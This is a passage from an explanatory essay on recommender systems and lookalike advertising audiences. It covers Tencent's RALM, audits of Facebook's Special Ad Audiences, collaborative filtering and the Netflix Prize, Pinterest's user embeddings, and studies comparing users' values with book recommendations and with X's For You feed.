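*Real-time Attention Based Look-alike Model for Recommender System* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2019) describes RALM, a system that falls between these methods. Engineers at Tencent, the Chinese company behind the messaging app WeChat, designed it and use it to recommend articles rather than advertisements. New and specialised articles have little history for an ordinary recommender to learn from, so RALM treats the people who have already clicked an article as a seed, keeping up to three million of the most recent, and looks for similar readers.

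RALM first sorts the seed into 20 clusters of similar people, and it repeats the sorting every five minutes. It represents each cluster by the average of its members, so it still averages, but within groups whose members are alike. It then combines the clusters into two summaries using attention weights, which are learned numbers that set how much each cluster counts. The global summary is the same for every reader and gives less weight to clusters that look like noise. The local summary changes with the reader, because clusters relevant to that reader count for more. The final score is

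0.3 × similarity to the global summary + 0.7 × similarity to the local summary.

In the hen-house example, the two clusters would be at (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without any learned adjustment, Tencent's local attention formula gives the animal-welfare cluster a weight of 0.68 and the traditional one 0.32 in Ruth's local summary, so her local similarity is 0.91. With a global summary at (0.5, 0.5), her final score is 0.85, up from 0.71 under plain averaging. The in-between user still scores 1, because both clusters are equally relevant to that user. The weights help people who resemble one part of a mixed seed, but they do not by themselves penalise people who fall between the parts. Tencent trains the weights and the embeddings on real clicks, so the model could learn to separate in-between readers if they tend to ignore the article.

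Attention produced a modest gain in tests on WeChat records. RALM scored 0.601, compared with 0.584 for a version that simply averaged the seed, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of clicked articles above unclicked ones. In Liu and colleagues' live experiment in November and December 2018, the share of recommendations that people clicked rose by 1 per cent and the number of article categories they read in a day rose by 8 per cent. The experiment tested the whole system, so we can't tell how much of either increase came from the attention weights.

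### Removing protected traits from the model

A lookalike audience can reproduce traits of its seed that the advertiser never mentions, even when the platform tries to exclude them. In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide housing advertisements from protected groups. When they settled a year later, Facebook agreed to build a separate version of lookalikes for housing, credit and job advertisements, which it called Special Ad Audiences. This version ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school and zip code when it looked for similar people.

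Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether Special Ad audiences were less skewed than ordinary lookalike audiences. They drew seeds of 10,000 people from public voter records in New York and North Carolina, built both kinds of audience from each seed, and showed them the same plain advertisement for Google's search engine. When the seed contained only women, women made up 96.1 per cent of viewers in the ordinary audience and 91.2 per cent in the Special Ad audience. When the seed contained people aged 18 to 24, the viewers' average age was about 22 in both audiences.

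Facebook did not report viewers' race or politics, so the researchers estimated them. They uploaded large lists of voters whose race or party they knew, and measured how much Facebook's estimate of an audience's size fell when they excluded each list. They used the drop to calculate what share of each list was in the audience.

| Seed | Ordinary lookalike: same group | Ordinary lookalike: other group | Special Ad: same group | Special Ad: other group |
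|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | 61.0% | 16.0% | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | 42.0% | 16.9% | 35.8% | 10.4% |
| Democrats | 51.6% | 31.8% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| Republicans | 50.0% | 28.1% | 47.0% | 25.0% |

An ordinary lookalike audience built from Black voters included 3.8 times as large a share of the Black list as of the white list. For the Special Ad audience, the ratio was 5.1, a larger skew by this measure. But when Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 more seeds of each kind, they judged the Special Ad skew to be slightly smaller than the ordinary one. They caution that most people in these audiences were on none of their lists, so the figures only suggest the makeup of the full audiences.

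The model could reproduce a trait it was never given because other information correlates with that trait. Suppose 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men like a certain page. A single like reveals little about someone's gender. But if there were 101 such pages and the likes were independent of one another, guessing that anyone who liked more than half of them was a woman would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Real likes are not independent, so a model would need more of them, which Facebook has.

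In August 2019, the US housing department proposed a rule that would let companies defend an algorithm by showing that its inputs were not close substitutes for protected traits. In the example above, no single page is a close substitute for gender, but the pages together reveal it. Sapiezynski and colleagues argue that removing protected inputs is not enough to prevent discrimination.

They also tested the tool as an employer might use it. They generated every address with two to five letters before "@fb.com", about 12.4 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users, who were presumably its own staff. When a job advertisement was shown to the Special Ad audience built from these people, 88 per cent of the viewers were men, and nearly half were men aged 25 to 34. For an audience built from random Americans, 54 per cent of the viewers were men.

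The audit did not measure anyone's values. The closest thing it measured was party registration, which carried over from seed to audience less strongly than race did. An audience built from Democrats included people on the Democratic list at only about 1.6 times the rate of people on the Republican list. If people's behaviour reflects their values similarly weakly, an audience built from customers who value tradition would lean towards tradition but include many people who don't care for it.

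### The 2022 housing settlement

Facebook's delivery system can also skew who sees an advertisement, even when the audience is balanced. When Sapiezynski and colleagues showed different job advertisements to the audience built from random Americans, women made up 72 per cent of those who saw one for supermarket work, and men made up 66 per cent of those who saw one for work in artificial intelligence.

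In June 2022, the US Department of Justice sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act over how it selected audiences for housing advertisements and how it delivered those advertisements, and announced a settlement the same day. Meta agreed to stop offering Special Ad Audiences for housing by the end of the year and to pay the maximum penalty under the law, $115,054. It also agreed to build a system to reduce differences in sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing advertisement and the people who saw it.

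The 2019 settlement limited what information the model could use, and the 2022 settlement also addressed who saw the advertisements. Both of the changes Meta promised in 2022 were necessary, because a system that makes viewers match the eligible audience would not correct a skew in the eligible audience itself, like the one the audit found in Special Ad Audiences.

Platforms have since restricted some seed audiences outside housing. In September 2025, Meta began blocking audiences that suggest a health condition or financial status, such as arthritis or a high income. The block depends on recognising what an audience suggests, and the audit gives reason to doubt that it catches every such audience, since a customer list with a harmless name can still be full of people with the same illness.

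### From limits to suggestions

An advertisement aimed at a 1 per cent lookalike used to go only to people in that 1 per cent. In 2021, according to Jon Loomer Digital, Meta added an optional setting that let its system show advertisements to people outside the lookalike when this was likely to improve results, and it later made the expansion compulsory for more and more kinds of campaign. Meta's *Advantage Targeting*, updated in June 2026, lists 21 goals for which the expansion is always on, including clicks, app installs, store visits and sales on the advertiser's website. Reach, the goal of showing an advertisement to as many people as possible, is not on the list. Limits on location, age and gender still apply when the expansion is on.

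Meta has also encouraged advertisers to let its software choose their audience from the start. Mahon (2025), in *Marketing API*, announced to developers that new sets of advertisements would either use Meta's automatic audience by default or require the advertiser to switch it on or off.

A lookalike audience may have little effect once it is only a suggestion. In 2023, Meta told advertisers that it would "prioritize audiences matching this profile before searching more widely", but Jon Loomer Digital's *Meta No Longer Prioritizes Suggestions (Plus Manus AI and 4 Updates)* reports that Meta has since changed that wording. The site's author found that suggesting an age range, a gender or a customer list made no noticeable difference to who saw his advertisements. This is one practitioner's experience, and Meta's reports don't allow the same check for lookalikes.

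Google has moved in the same direction, though less far. *Google quietly strips Lookalikes hard targeting control in Demand Gen*, from the trade news site PPC Land, reports that since March 2026 the 2.5, 5 and 10 per cent settings in Demand Gen have by default been only signals to the delivery system. Advertisers who wanted to keep the old limits had to apply through a form. *Google Video campaigns gain the Lookalike reach controls Demand Gen lost* (PPC Land, September 2026) reports that the settings remain firm limits in Google's Video campaigns.

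In the second quarter of 2026, Meta's automated campaigns were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of more than $75 billion, up from about $20 billion at the end of 2024, according to PPC Land. They accounted for about a third of Meta's advertising revenue that quarter. The share of spending that can go beyond a lookalike is probably higher, because Meta counts a campaign as fully automated only if its budget, audience and placement are all automatic, while the compulsory expansion depends only on the campaign's goal. By late 2026, advertisers could still build lookalikes on both platforms, but on Meta they could no longer confine most sales campaigns to them.

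Meta still uses the underlying method. It offers a type of lookalike audience seeded with people who responded to an advertiser's earlier advertisements over a period of up to 180 days, and it keeps updating the model as more people respond. Jon Loomer Digital calls Meta's automatic targeting "one big lookalike audience", since it too looks for people similar to those who have already bought or clicked. The advertiser now chooses a goal, and the people who respond replace the uploaded list. Early buyers could then have a large influence on who sees the advertisement. If traditional families bought the first few hundred hen houses, the system might show the advertisement mostly to similar families and learn little about people like Ruth.

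Finding likely buyers is different from persuading people to buy. PPC Land cites one test in which Meta's automated campaigns caused only 17 per cent of the purchases that Meta credited to them. A single test can't establish whether that is typical, but if it is, most of the credited buyers would have bought anyway, and the system mainly finds people who already want the product.

### Whether the profile is set in advance

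A lookalike system ranks Ruth separately for each campaign and doesn't assign her to a lasting type. She may rank in the top 1 per cent of the country for similarity to the hen-house company's seed, but near the bottom for similarity to a motorcycle company's. Each ranking changes every few days as the platform refreshes it. Her embedding lasts longer, since a platform can reuse it for many campaigns, but it also changes as she buys and watches new things.

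Whether Ruth is in the audience still depends on other people. With the same record, she could move into or out of the audience if the company uploaded a different list of customers. The cut-off admits a fixed share of the population, so she could also drop out if enough other users came to resemble the seed more closely than she does. The advertiser's aim determines whether the seed consists of buyers, visitors or people who installed an app. The profile is therefore built for each campaign from other people's behaviour, to suit the advertiser's purpose.

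Such a profile reflects Ruth's values only to the extent that people who act like her share her reasons. Some of the hen-house company's customers worry about factory farming, while others want to live as their grandparents did. The company's seed records their purchases but not their reasons, so the company may well predict correctly that Ruth will buy a hen house and still send her an advertisement that appeals to a nostalgia she doesn't share.

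## Collaborative filtering: predicting one person from many

Recommenders often use collaborative filtering to find items a person might like, predicting her response to an item from the responses of people with similar records. An advertiser building a lookalike audience instead starts with a product and looks for people who might buy it. The advertiser also chooses a seed audience to serve as examples, whereas in collaborative filtering everyone who uses the service supplies them.

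Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain that collaborative filtering can work from past behaviour alone, without information about the items themselves, so a company can use it for films, news or shoes. It works poorly for new users and new items because there is no past behaviour to learn from.

### Neighbouring users and neighbouring items

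The earliest collaborative filters matched users who had similar tastes. If Ruth had rated three films highly, the system would find other people who liked the same three and recommend whatever else most of them liked.

Later systems compared items instead. Two films count as similar if people who rated both tended to rate them alike, whatever the films are about. To predict Ruth's rating of a film she hasn't seen, the system finds the most similar films among those she has rated, typically 20 to 50 of them, and checks whether she liked them more or less than expected. Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, give the usual rule:

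predicted rating = baseline + Σ(similarity × deviation) / Σ(similarity).

The baseline is the rating the system would predict without information about Ruth's particular tastes. The deviation is her rating of a neighbouring film minus that film's baseline. Suppose the baseline for a new film is 3.9 stars. Ruth rated one neighbour, with a similarity of 0.8, one star above its baseline, and another, with a similarity of 0.2, half a star below. The average of her deviations, weighted by similarity, is 0.7, so the system predicts 4.6 stars.

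Koren and Bell note that companies like the item method partly because they can explain its recommendations to users, who know the films they have rated but not the strangers who share their tastes. A service can tell Ruth that it recommends a film because she liked a documentary about hens. This makes the recommendation seem based on her history alone, but the link between the two films comes from other people's ratings.

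### The Netflix Prize and matrix factorisation

In October 2006, the film rental company Netflix opened a competition to improve its recommender, Cinematch, and released about 100 million ratings for competitors to learn from. The ratings came from about 480,000 customers and covered about 18,000 films, but almost 99 per cent of possible customer-film pairs had no rating (*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, 2012). Competitors had to predict ratings that Netflix had held back.

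Cinematch's typical error was 0.9514 stars, by a measure that gives extra weight to large mistakes. After almost three years, a team won the grand prize by reducing that error to below 0.8563, an improvement of about 10 per cent, or less than a tenth of a star.

Most of the successful entries used matrix factorisation, which represents every customer and every film by a list of numbers, or vector. The predicted rating has four parts:

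predicted rating = μ + b(user) + b(item) + q(item) · p(user).

Here μ is the average of all ratings, which was 3.6 in the Netflix data. The user bias, b(user), is how far above or below average this person tends to rate, and the item bias, b(item), is how far above or below average people tend to rate this film. The last term multiplies the film's vector q by the user's vector p, number by number, and adds up the results. Only this term depends on the match between the person and the film.

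Suppose the average rating is 3.6 stars, people rate a film about a family farm 0.4 above that, and Ruth tends to rate films 0.3 below it. Without the last term, her predicted rating is 3.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 3.7. If her vector is (0.9, −0.5) and the film's is (1.0, 0.4), the last term is 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the prediction rises to 4.4.

The computer calculates these vectors from the known ratings. In one common procedure, it goes through the ratings one at a time, predicts each, and slightly adjusts the user's and the film's numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this until the predictions stop improving. Each of Ruth's ratings therefore changes the vector of the film she rated, which affects the predictions for everyone else.

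The model can also learn from which items people don't rate. *Netflix Prize Summary* (2011) gives the example of someone who has rated neither of the first two *Lord of the Rings* films. A neighbourhood model that accounts for missing ratings will predict a lower rating for the third film.

### What the learned dimensions measure

Koren and colleagues describe models with 20 to 100 dimensions, or factors. They could interpret the two most important ones in the Netflix data. One ran from crude comedies and horror films, aimed at men or adolescents, to serious films with strong female leads, and the other from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. Other factors may be "completely uninterpretable".

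These factors are dimensions of taste in films. People can give the same ratings for different reasons, so a person's values may affect where she falls on a factor even if they can't be inferred from it. Netflix's customers were anonymous, and the data included no answers to a values questionnaire that could have shown whether any factor correlated with how much customers valued tradition or care for others.

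If we rotate all the users' vectors and all the films' vectors in the same way, the products between them don't change, so the predictions don't either. Training therefore determines where people and films lie relative to one another, but not which direction counts as the first factor. Researchers usually choose the directions that account for most of the differences in ratings. A value such as tradition, if the ratings reflect it at all, could be spread across dozens of factors.

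Koren and colleagues let each user's vector vary over time, since a fan of psychological thrillers may prefer crime dramas a year later. They also point out that an account's ratings may change because a different member of the household has started using it. The model can follow such changes without identifying whether they come from a change of taste, a change of person, or the effects of earlier recommendations on what someone watched and rated.

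### When a user is treated as average

A system that knows little about someone has to fill the gap with what it knows about everyone else. Koren and Bell give a simple formula for estimating a user's bias:

b(user) = sum of the user's deviations / (10 + number of ratings).

Each deviation is the user's rating minus both the overall average and the film's bias. The 10 has the same effect as adding ten imaginary ratings that are exactly as expected. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the estimate towards the average. The table shows the result for someone who always rates films 2 points higher than expected.

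| Number of ratings | Sum of deviations | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 20 | 1.00 |
| 90 | 180 | 1.80 |
| 208 (the Netflix average) | 416 | 1.91 |

After two ratings, the system treats this enthusiastic person as nearly average, but after ninety its estimate reflects most of the difference between them and the average user. This shrinkage toward the average makes predictions more accurate overall, because two high ratings may be due to chance. Similarly, someone who gets an extreme score on a values questionnaire usually gets a less extreme one the next time.

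Ruth's bias raises or lowers all her predictions equally, so it doesn't change the order of her recommendations. Her vector does change the order, and shrinkage affects it too. During training, the system penalises large numbers in the vectors, so they stay close to zero unless larger numbers fit the ratings better. If a model has 50 factors and Ruth has rated two films, her ratings can move her vector in at most two directions, those of the two films' vectors. Her vector stays close to zero in every other direction, so those directions do little to make her ranking differ from the general one. If she had rated no films, the system would recommend the ones that people in general rate most highly.

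Unusual tastes are also harder to learn because few people share them. To calculate how similar two films are, Koren and Bell multiply the correlation between their ratings by (n − 1)/(n − 1 + 100), where n is the number of people who rated both. If 1,001 people rated both and the correlation is 0.8, the similarity is 0.73. If only 11 people did, the same correlation gives 0.07. Ruth might have rated hundreds of films about rare breeds of hen, but the system would learn little from them because hardly anyone else had rated them.

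Newer systems have the same problem. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, warn that models can systematically underestimate the appeal of items associated with minority users and niche interests. People who get less relevant recommendations engage less, which gives the system less data about them. The model's estimate of a person with unusual tastes can therefore stay close to the average.

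### Averaging within one person

A system can also have a great deal of data about someone and still misrepresent their interests by averaging it. Pinterest is a site where people save images, called pins, to themed boards. *PinnerSage*, a paper by Pinterest engineers (Pal, Eksombatchai and colleagues, 2020), describes a user interested in painting, shoes and science fiction. Each pin is represented by 256 numbers, called an embedding. When the engineers averaged the embeddings of three of this user's pins, one from each interest, the result was closest to pins about energy-boosting breakfasts.

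The average of the three interests can be closer to something outside them than to any of the three, as can happen with an advertiser's mixed seed audience. If the interests have nothing in common, the average has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each.

Pal and colleagues tested how often a user's embedding had a similarity of at least 0.8 with the next pin the user saved or clicked. Compared with using only the last pin as the embedding, an average weighted towards recent pins succeeded 25 per cent more often. Dividing a user's past pins into three clusters, and using the cluster closest to the next pin, succeeded 98 per cent more often. A real system can't identify the closest cluster in advance, so the 98 per cent figure is a potential gain rather than Pinterest's actual result.

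The PinnerSage system gives each user several embeddings. It takes the pins the user saved or clicked in the past 90 days and starts with each in its own cluster. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose combination adds least to the variation within clusters, and stops when the remaining clusters are too far apart. A light user has three to five clusters and a heavy user has 75 to 100. PinnerSage represents each cluster by its most central pin, which is always one the user chose, because averaging pins could produce an embedding near an unrelated topic, such as breakfasts.

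PinnerSage recommends pins by picking three clusters at a time, favouring those with many recent pins, and finding similar pins. In live experiments, this increased engagement on Pinterest's home feed and with its shopping recommendations. It also measures an interest's importance by how often and how recently someone acted on it. If Ruth looks at kitchen tiles every evening for a month, tiles will count for more than animal welfare in her profile, and any interest she hasn't acted on for 90 days will disappear from it.

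### From ratings to sequences

Pinterest soon went back to one embedding per user for many purposes. Pancha, Zhai and colleagues (2022) explain in *PinnerFormer* that storing 20 or more embeddings per user took too many resources for the models that rank pins. Those models had usually received a weighted combination of a user's PinnerSage embeddings, which brought back some of the averaging that PinnerSage was meant to avoid.

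PinnerFormer, which Pinterest has used since autumn 2021, replaces the weighted combination with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. The transformer processes a user's most recent actions from the past year in order, along with each action's type and duration. It learns to produce an embedding close to those of the pins the user will save, click or look at for more than ten seconds over the following weeks. In tests on past data, this single embedding reflected people's longer-term interests better than PinnerSage did.

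PinnerFormer trains the embeddings of users and pins together, which Pal and colleagues had avoided. They warned that if a user likes painting, shoes and science fiction, joint training pulls pins about these unrelated subjects closer together. In the same way, it could place hen videos near videos praising large families, and so bring the family videos into Ruth's feed before she had watched one.

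By 2026, the two-tower model had become the standard design for finding candidates, according to De Pasquale and colleagues. One neural network turns the user's history and characteristics into an embedding, another does the same for each item, and the system retrieves the items whose embeddings best match the user's. A more detailed model then ranks them. The networks can use far more information than contestants for the Netflix Prize had, but they still place people and items in one shared space.

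Generative recommenders, which some companies had put into use by 2025, represent each item as a short code. They are trained on many users' histories to produce the code of the next item, much as a language model produces the next word. The input is Ruth's own actions, in order, so the prediction can depend on details that an average would lose. But the model learns from everyone else what tends to follow such a sequence, and two people with identical inputs get the same predictions.

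Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) argue in *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* that, despite such advances, researchers still make the old mistake of treating behaviour as the truth about what people want. A model trained to predict the next click learns to reproduce people's past choices, along with whatever influenced them, including earlier recommenders. Tests on the same records can't reward it for recommending something better that the person never saw. Said and colleagues also criticise researchers for adopting large language models without considering how far the models had memorised the common test datasets.

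### Whether personalisation is personal

Social scientists have questioned whether such recommendations are personal. Lury and Day (2019), in *Algorithmic Personalization as a Mode of Individuation*, start from the premise that personalisation is "never about only one person". They sum up collaborative filtering as "People like you like things like this", so a recommendation depends on who counts as like you.

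Lury and Day describe collaborative filtering as grouping people by their behaviour rather than filing them under fixed types. A market researcher using VALS decided what a Belonger was before looking for any. In collaborative filtering, each new rating can change both who belongs to a group and what the group has in common. The system therefore specifies a person precisely, but only for the moment and in relation to others. Lury and Day conclude that personalisation also constrains who people can be, since what someone sees next depends on what people like her have done.

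*Self and others in algorithmic governmentality* (2026) develops a similar argument. Recommendations seem to create a world adapted to one person, but the system models that person using other people's data. It averages, splits up and recombines this data until the people it came from are unrecognisable. If Ruth joined a club because of its members, she could meet them and decide that she isn't like them after all, but she can't do this with the thousands of strangers whose viewing determines her feed.

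A defender of these systems can reply that a person described along many dimensions is no longer just a member of a group. A model that recorded only whether someone was high or low on each of 50 factors could still distinguish about 1.1 quadrillion profiles, more than 100,000 for every person alive. Real embeddings use finer numbers and often more dimensions, so Ruth's vector is probably hers alone. PinnerSage would also represent her by pins she had chosen herself.

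This reply answers the charge that the systems lump people together, but a unique description of a person can still be a poor one. The factors come from patterns that many users share, so the model can place Ruth anywhere in the space but can't easily add a dimension that matters only to her. To learn that she likes hens but dislikes videos about traditional families, the model needs a factor that separates the two, and it will find that factor only if enough other people like one without the other. Her own reactions can then place her on the correct side.

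Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing how well the systems predict for people who combine common tastes in uncommon ways. Lury and Day make a conceptual argument and don't measure this, and average accuracy may not reveal it. Even perfect predictions of what Ruth will click or rate highly wouldn't show that her recommendations fit her values.

### Readers' values and their book recommendations

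*On the Same Page?* (Doting, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined this last question using 1.4 million English reviews that 17,673 people had written on Goodreads, a site where readers rate and discuss books. None of them had answered a values questionnaire. Doting instead estimated their values with a dictionary that links 1,080 English words to Schwartz's ten original values, counting how often each reader used words for each value. Doting then analysed the descriptions of the ten or so books at the top of a recommendation list in the same way to produce a value profile for the list.

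Doting then compared the two rankings of values using Kendall's tau, which measures how often both rankings put a pair of values in the same order. A score of 1 means complete agreement, −1 means complete disagreement, and unrelated rankings would score 0 on average. The mean across four standard recommenders was 0.24, which Doting calls weak alignment. Ten values make 45 pairs, so if there are no ties, a score of 0.24 means that about 28 pairs are in the same order, compared with 22 or 23 by chance.

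In a second round, the recommenders also received each reader's value profile.

| Recommender | Ratings only | With value profiles |
|---|---|---|
| UserKNN (neighbouring users) | 0.269 | 0.327 |
| BPRMF (matrix factorisation), first run | 0.269 | 0.352 |
| BPRMF, equal training | 0.336 | 0.352 |
| DeepFM (neural network combining many features) | 0.133 | 0.128 |
| SASRec (sequence model) | 0.289 | 0.327 |

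Alignment rose in three of the four recommenders and fell slightly in DeepFM, which performed poorly throughout and recommended the same few books to almost everyone. Most of the apparent gain for matrix factorisation came from longer training, as the version with value profiles had trained for 70 rounds and the version without them for 20. When Doting trained both versions for 70 rounds, the gain shrank from 31 to 5 per cent.

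Although the match improved, UserKNN's score for placing books that readers later rated highly near the top of the list fell by 46 per cent, and SASRec's fell by 30 per cent. UserKNN's recommendations also varied less from one reader to the next. Adding value profiles increased the number of readers to whom it recommended John Green's novel *The Fault in Our Stars* from 670 to 3,466, about a fifth of them all. This is an odd result for a system given more information about each person's values.

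The gains were also spread almost at random among readers. Only 7.7 per cent had better-matched lists in every comparison, and 4.7 per cent had worse ones in every comparison. If each of the four recommenders had independently had an even chance of helping or harming each reader, about 6 per cent would have fallen in each group.

Part of the alignment may reflect what most readers and most books have in common. Doting sorted the readers into two groups, one that mostly used words for benevolence and another that mostly used words for self-direction. Both groups ranked tradition last, and so did the average list from UserKNN, which ranked benevolence first and self-direction second. The Kendall's tau between that list and each group's average profile is 0.42 for the benevolence group and 0.38 for the self-direction group. These scores are higher than the typical individual's, partly because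 averages contain less noise, and they don't involve matching books to individuals.

The way Doting measured values could also produce alignment by itself. People who read romances write about love in their reviews, and the descriptions of other romances mention love too. A recommender that matched only genres would therefore appear to match values. Earlier research had found moderate agreement between the dictionary and people's questionnaire answers for seven of the ten values, but none for security, conformity or power. Comparing each reader's list with lists made for other readers of the same genres would help separate a match in values from a match in genre.

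## X's feed compared with its users' stated values

Epstein and colleagues asked people about their values, whereas Doting had to estimate readers' values from the words in their book reviews. Epstein's team then compared the answers with the posts in people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. They recruited 715 active American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and political party so that the sample would resemble the US population.

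Each participant installed a browser extension that saved two feeds. The Following feed contains posts from accounts the person follows. The For You feed is X's ranked selection of posts from those accounts and from accounts the person doesn't follow.

### What the ranking amplified

The researchers used posts from the accounts each user follows as a baseline and checked which of them X showed in the For You feed. If X is more likely to show Ruth posts that express tradition than other posts from the accounts she follows, its ranking amplifies tradition. This baseline separates the effect of the ranking from Ruth's choice of whom to follow. It also excludes posts from accounts she doesn't follow, so the results cover only part of her feed.

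A language model rated how strongly each post expressed each of Schwartz's nineteen values. The team had developed this method in *Whose Values?*, where two people's ratings of the same post correlated at only 0.201 on average. They trained GPT-4o on 600 posts that people largely agreed on how to rate, then adjusted its ratings to each person using 25 calibration questions. Its correlation with a person's own ratings rose from 0.165 to 0.334, which was higher than the correlation between people but still weak.

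Because a post can express several values at once, Epstein and colleagues compressed the nineteen ratings into four combined scores, which kept 90 per cent of the variation. They estimated how these scores related to X's selection of posts and converted the results into a coefficient for each value. They also estimated coefficients for Schwartz's four clusters. A positive coefficient means that X amplified posts expressing those values, and a negative one that it demoted them.

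| Cluster | Amplification coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conservation | 0.133 |
| Openness to change | 0.034 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.036 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.054 |

Of the individual values, X most strongly amplified conformity to rules (0.023), societal security (0.021) and tradition (0.017). It demoted caring (−0.012), dependability (−0.009), concern for all people (−0.006) and protection of nature (−0.003).

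This pattern doesn't fit Schwartz's circle, in which conservation and openness to change are opposites. X amplified both and demoted the other opposing pair. The circle describes people's priorities, so posts don't have to fit it, but X may also have been ranking posts by something correlated with the values, such as their subject. The researchers collected the feeds in the weeks before a presidential election, when posts about crime, borders and voting probably got a lot of attention. Such posts often express societal security and respect for rules.

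### Users' values and the amplified values

Epstein and colleagues then correlated each person's ranking of the nineteen values with two other rankings. The average correlation was 0.302 with how often each value appeared in posts from accounts the person followed, and −0.150 with how strongly X amplified each value. As a rough guide, for two values picked at random, the ranking from followed posts matches the user's order about 60 per cent of the time and the ranking from X's amplification matches it about 45 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

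The correlation was negative on average, but not for every user. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from −0.169 to −0.132. If the researchers calculated it from the spread between users in the usual way, the standard deviation is about 0.25. If the correlations also follow a bell curve, about 28 per cent of users would have had a positive one.

Followed accounts matched the values of Democrats and Republicans equally well, but the other comparisons differed by party.

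| Users' own values compared with | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified (replication) | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values users thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A preregistered replication again found the gap between the parties and the negative correlation for Democrats. The correlation for Republicans turned slightly positive, so the evidence that X's ranking goes against Republicans' values is weak. In an article for The Conversation that Stuff republished, three of the researchers describe the amplified content as more than four times more misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans. That ratio means little because the Republican figure is so close to zero that it changed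 sign in the replication.

A finished feed can also match a person's values fairly well even if those values correlate negatively with amplification. Suppose Ruth values caring more than tradition, and 40 per cent of the posts from accounts she follows express caring while 10 per cent express tradition. If the ranking changes these shares to 36 and 14 per cent, it demotes caring and amplifies tradition, but caring still appears more than twice as often. Ruth's For You feed would match her values less well than her Following feed, but might still match them fairly well.

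If X's ranking had led users to adopt the values it amplifies, those values should rank high among its users, and the correlation should be positive. The negative correlation is therefore evidence against a large effect of this kind. The researchers could have missed a smaller effect because they measured each person's values only once. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did find that seven weeks of the ranked feed shifted people's political opinions.

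### Replies and the confrontation effect

Epstein and colleagues suggest that X's ranking gives too much weight to replies made in arguments. For 24 hours after the extension saved the feeds, it recorded which posts people liked, reposted and replied to. People mostly liked and reposted posts that expressed values they held. The posts they replied to matched their values much less well, probably because people often reply to object. Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz named this the confrontation effect in a 2024 paper on why users engage more with posts that contradict their ideology.

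Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded engagement, but X's ranking gives them extra weight. The ranking model predicts how likely a user is to take each of many actions on a post, multiplies each probability by a fixed weight, and adds up the results. Twitter published its weights in 2023. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that a predicted reply counted as much as 27 retweets and a predicted like as much as half a retweet, so a reply counted as much as 54 likes. Twitter soon changed the published file, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* notes. Epstein and colleagues, who consulted the file in 2026, say a reply counts as much as up to 27 likes.

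Suppose the model gives Ruth a 10 per cent chance of liking a hen-rescue video and a 0.2 per cent chance of replying to it. Another post makes fun of people who worry about factory farming, and the model gives her a 1 per cent chance of liking it and a 2 per cent chance of replying. If a reply counts as 27 likes and we ignore other actions, the scores are:

- hen-rescue video: 0.10 + 27 × 0.002 = 0.154
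- mocking post: 0.01 + 27 × 0.02 = 0.55

The mocking post ranks higher, although Ruth is more than three times as likely to react to the video. If she replies to the post, the model will raise its estimate of her chance of replying to similar ones, and she will see more of them. Epstein and colleagues call this loop a flywheel and suggest that the effect is faster for Democrats because more of the posts they reply to conflict with their values.

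Replies could have this much influence despite being rare. If 6.8 per cent of actions are replies worth 27 likes each, and every other action counts as one like, replies account for about two thirds of the total score.

There is much less evidence that the loop produced the results. The data include only 961 labelled acts of engagement, from 149 people. If 6.8 per cent of those acts were replies, the estimated pattern across nineteen values is based on about 65 replies, or a few dozen for each party. People also wrote these replies after the extension had saved their feeds, so the replies can't have caused the amplification and can only serve as a proxy for earlier ones. X may also have been using different weights by autumn 2024, since platforms change them often.

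X's ranking may instead promote posts that are popular with everyone. Epstein and colleagues found that the values in posts with many likes, reposts and replies across the platform matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Earlier, in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi found that Twitter's ranking showed posts with no likes 88 per cent less than their baseline would have. They calculated like rates weeks after publication, so some posts may have had no likes partly because the ranking had shown them to fewer people. But if popularity explains the pattern, other people's reactions could fill Ruth's feed with posts she dislikes even if she never argued with anyone.

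Epstein and colleagues describe their findings as consistent with the confrontation effect and call for a causal test. Epstein also told 404 Media that the study was observational (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026). Two accounts written for the public are less careful. The article in The Conversation calls the weight on replies "the smoking gun". *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The study's data point the other way, since likes and reposts, which made up more than 90 per cent of engagement, went mostly to posts that matched people's values.

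### One set of coefficients for everyone

The correlation of −0.150 doesn't necessarily show that X misjudges each user individually. Epstein and colleagues report one amplification coefficient for each of nineteen values, and they appear to compare every participant's values with this same set. Their model included random effects for users, which allow for differences between people's feeds, but the published correlations don't seem to use separate coefficients for each person.

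If so, the study compares many people's priorities with one list. To see what follows, we can rank the four clusters by how much X amplified them and compare that ranking with invented ones for Ruth and her grandfather.

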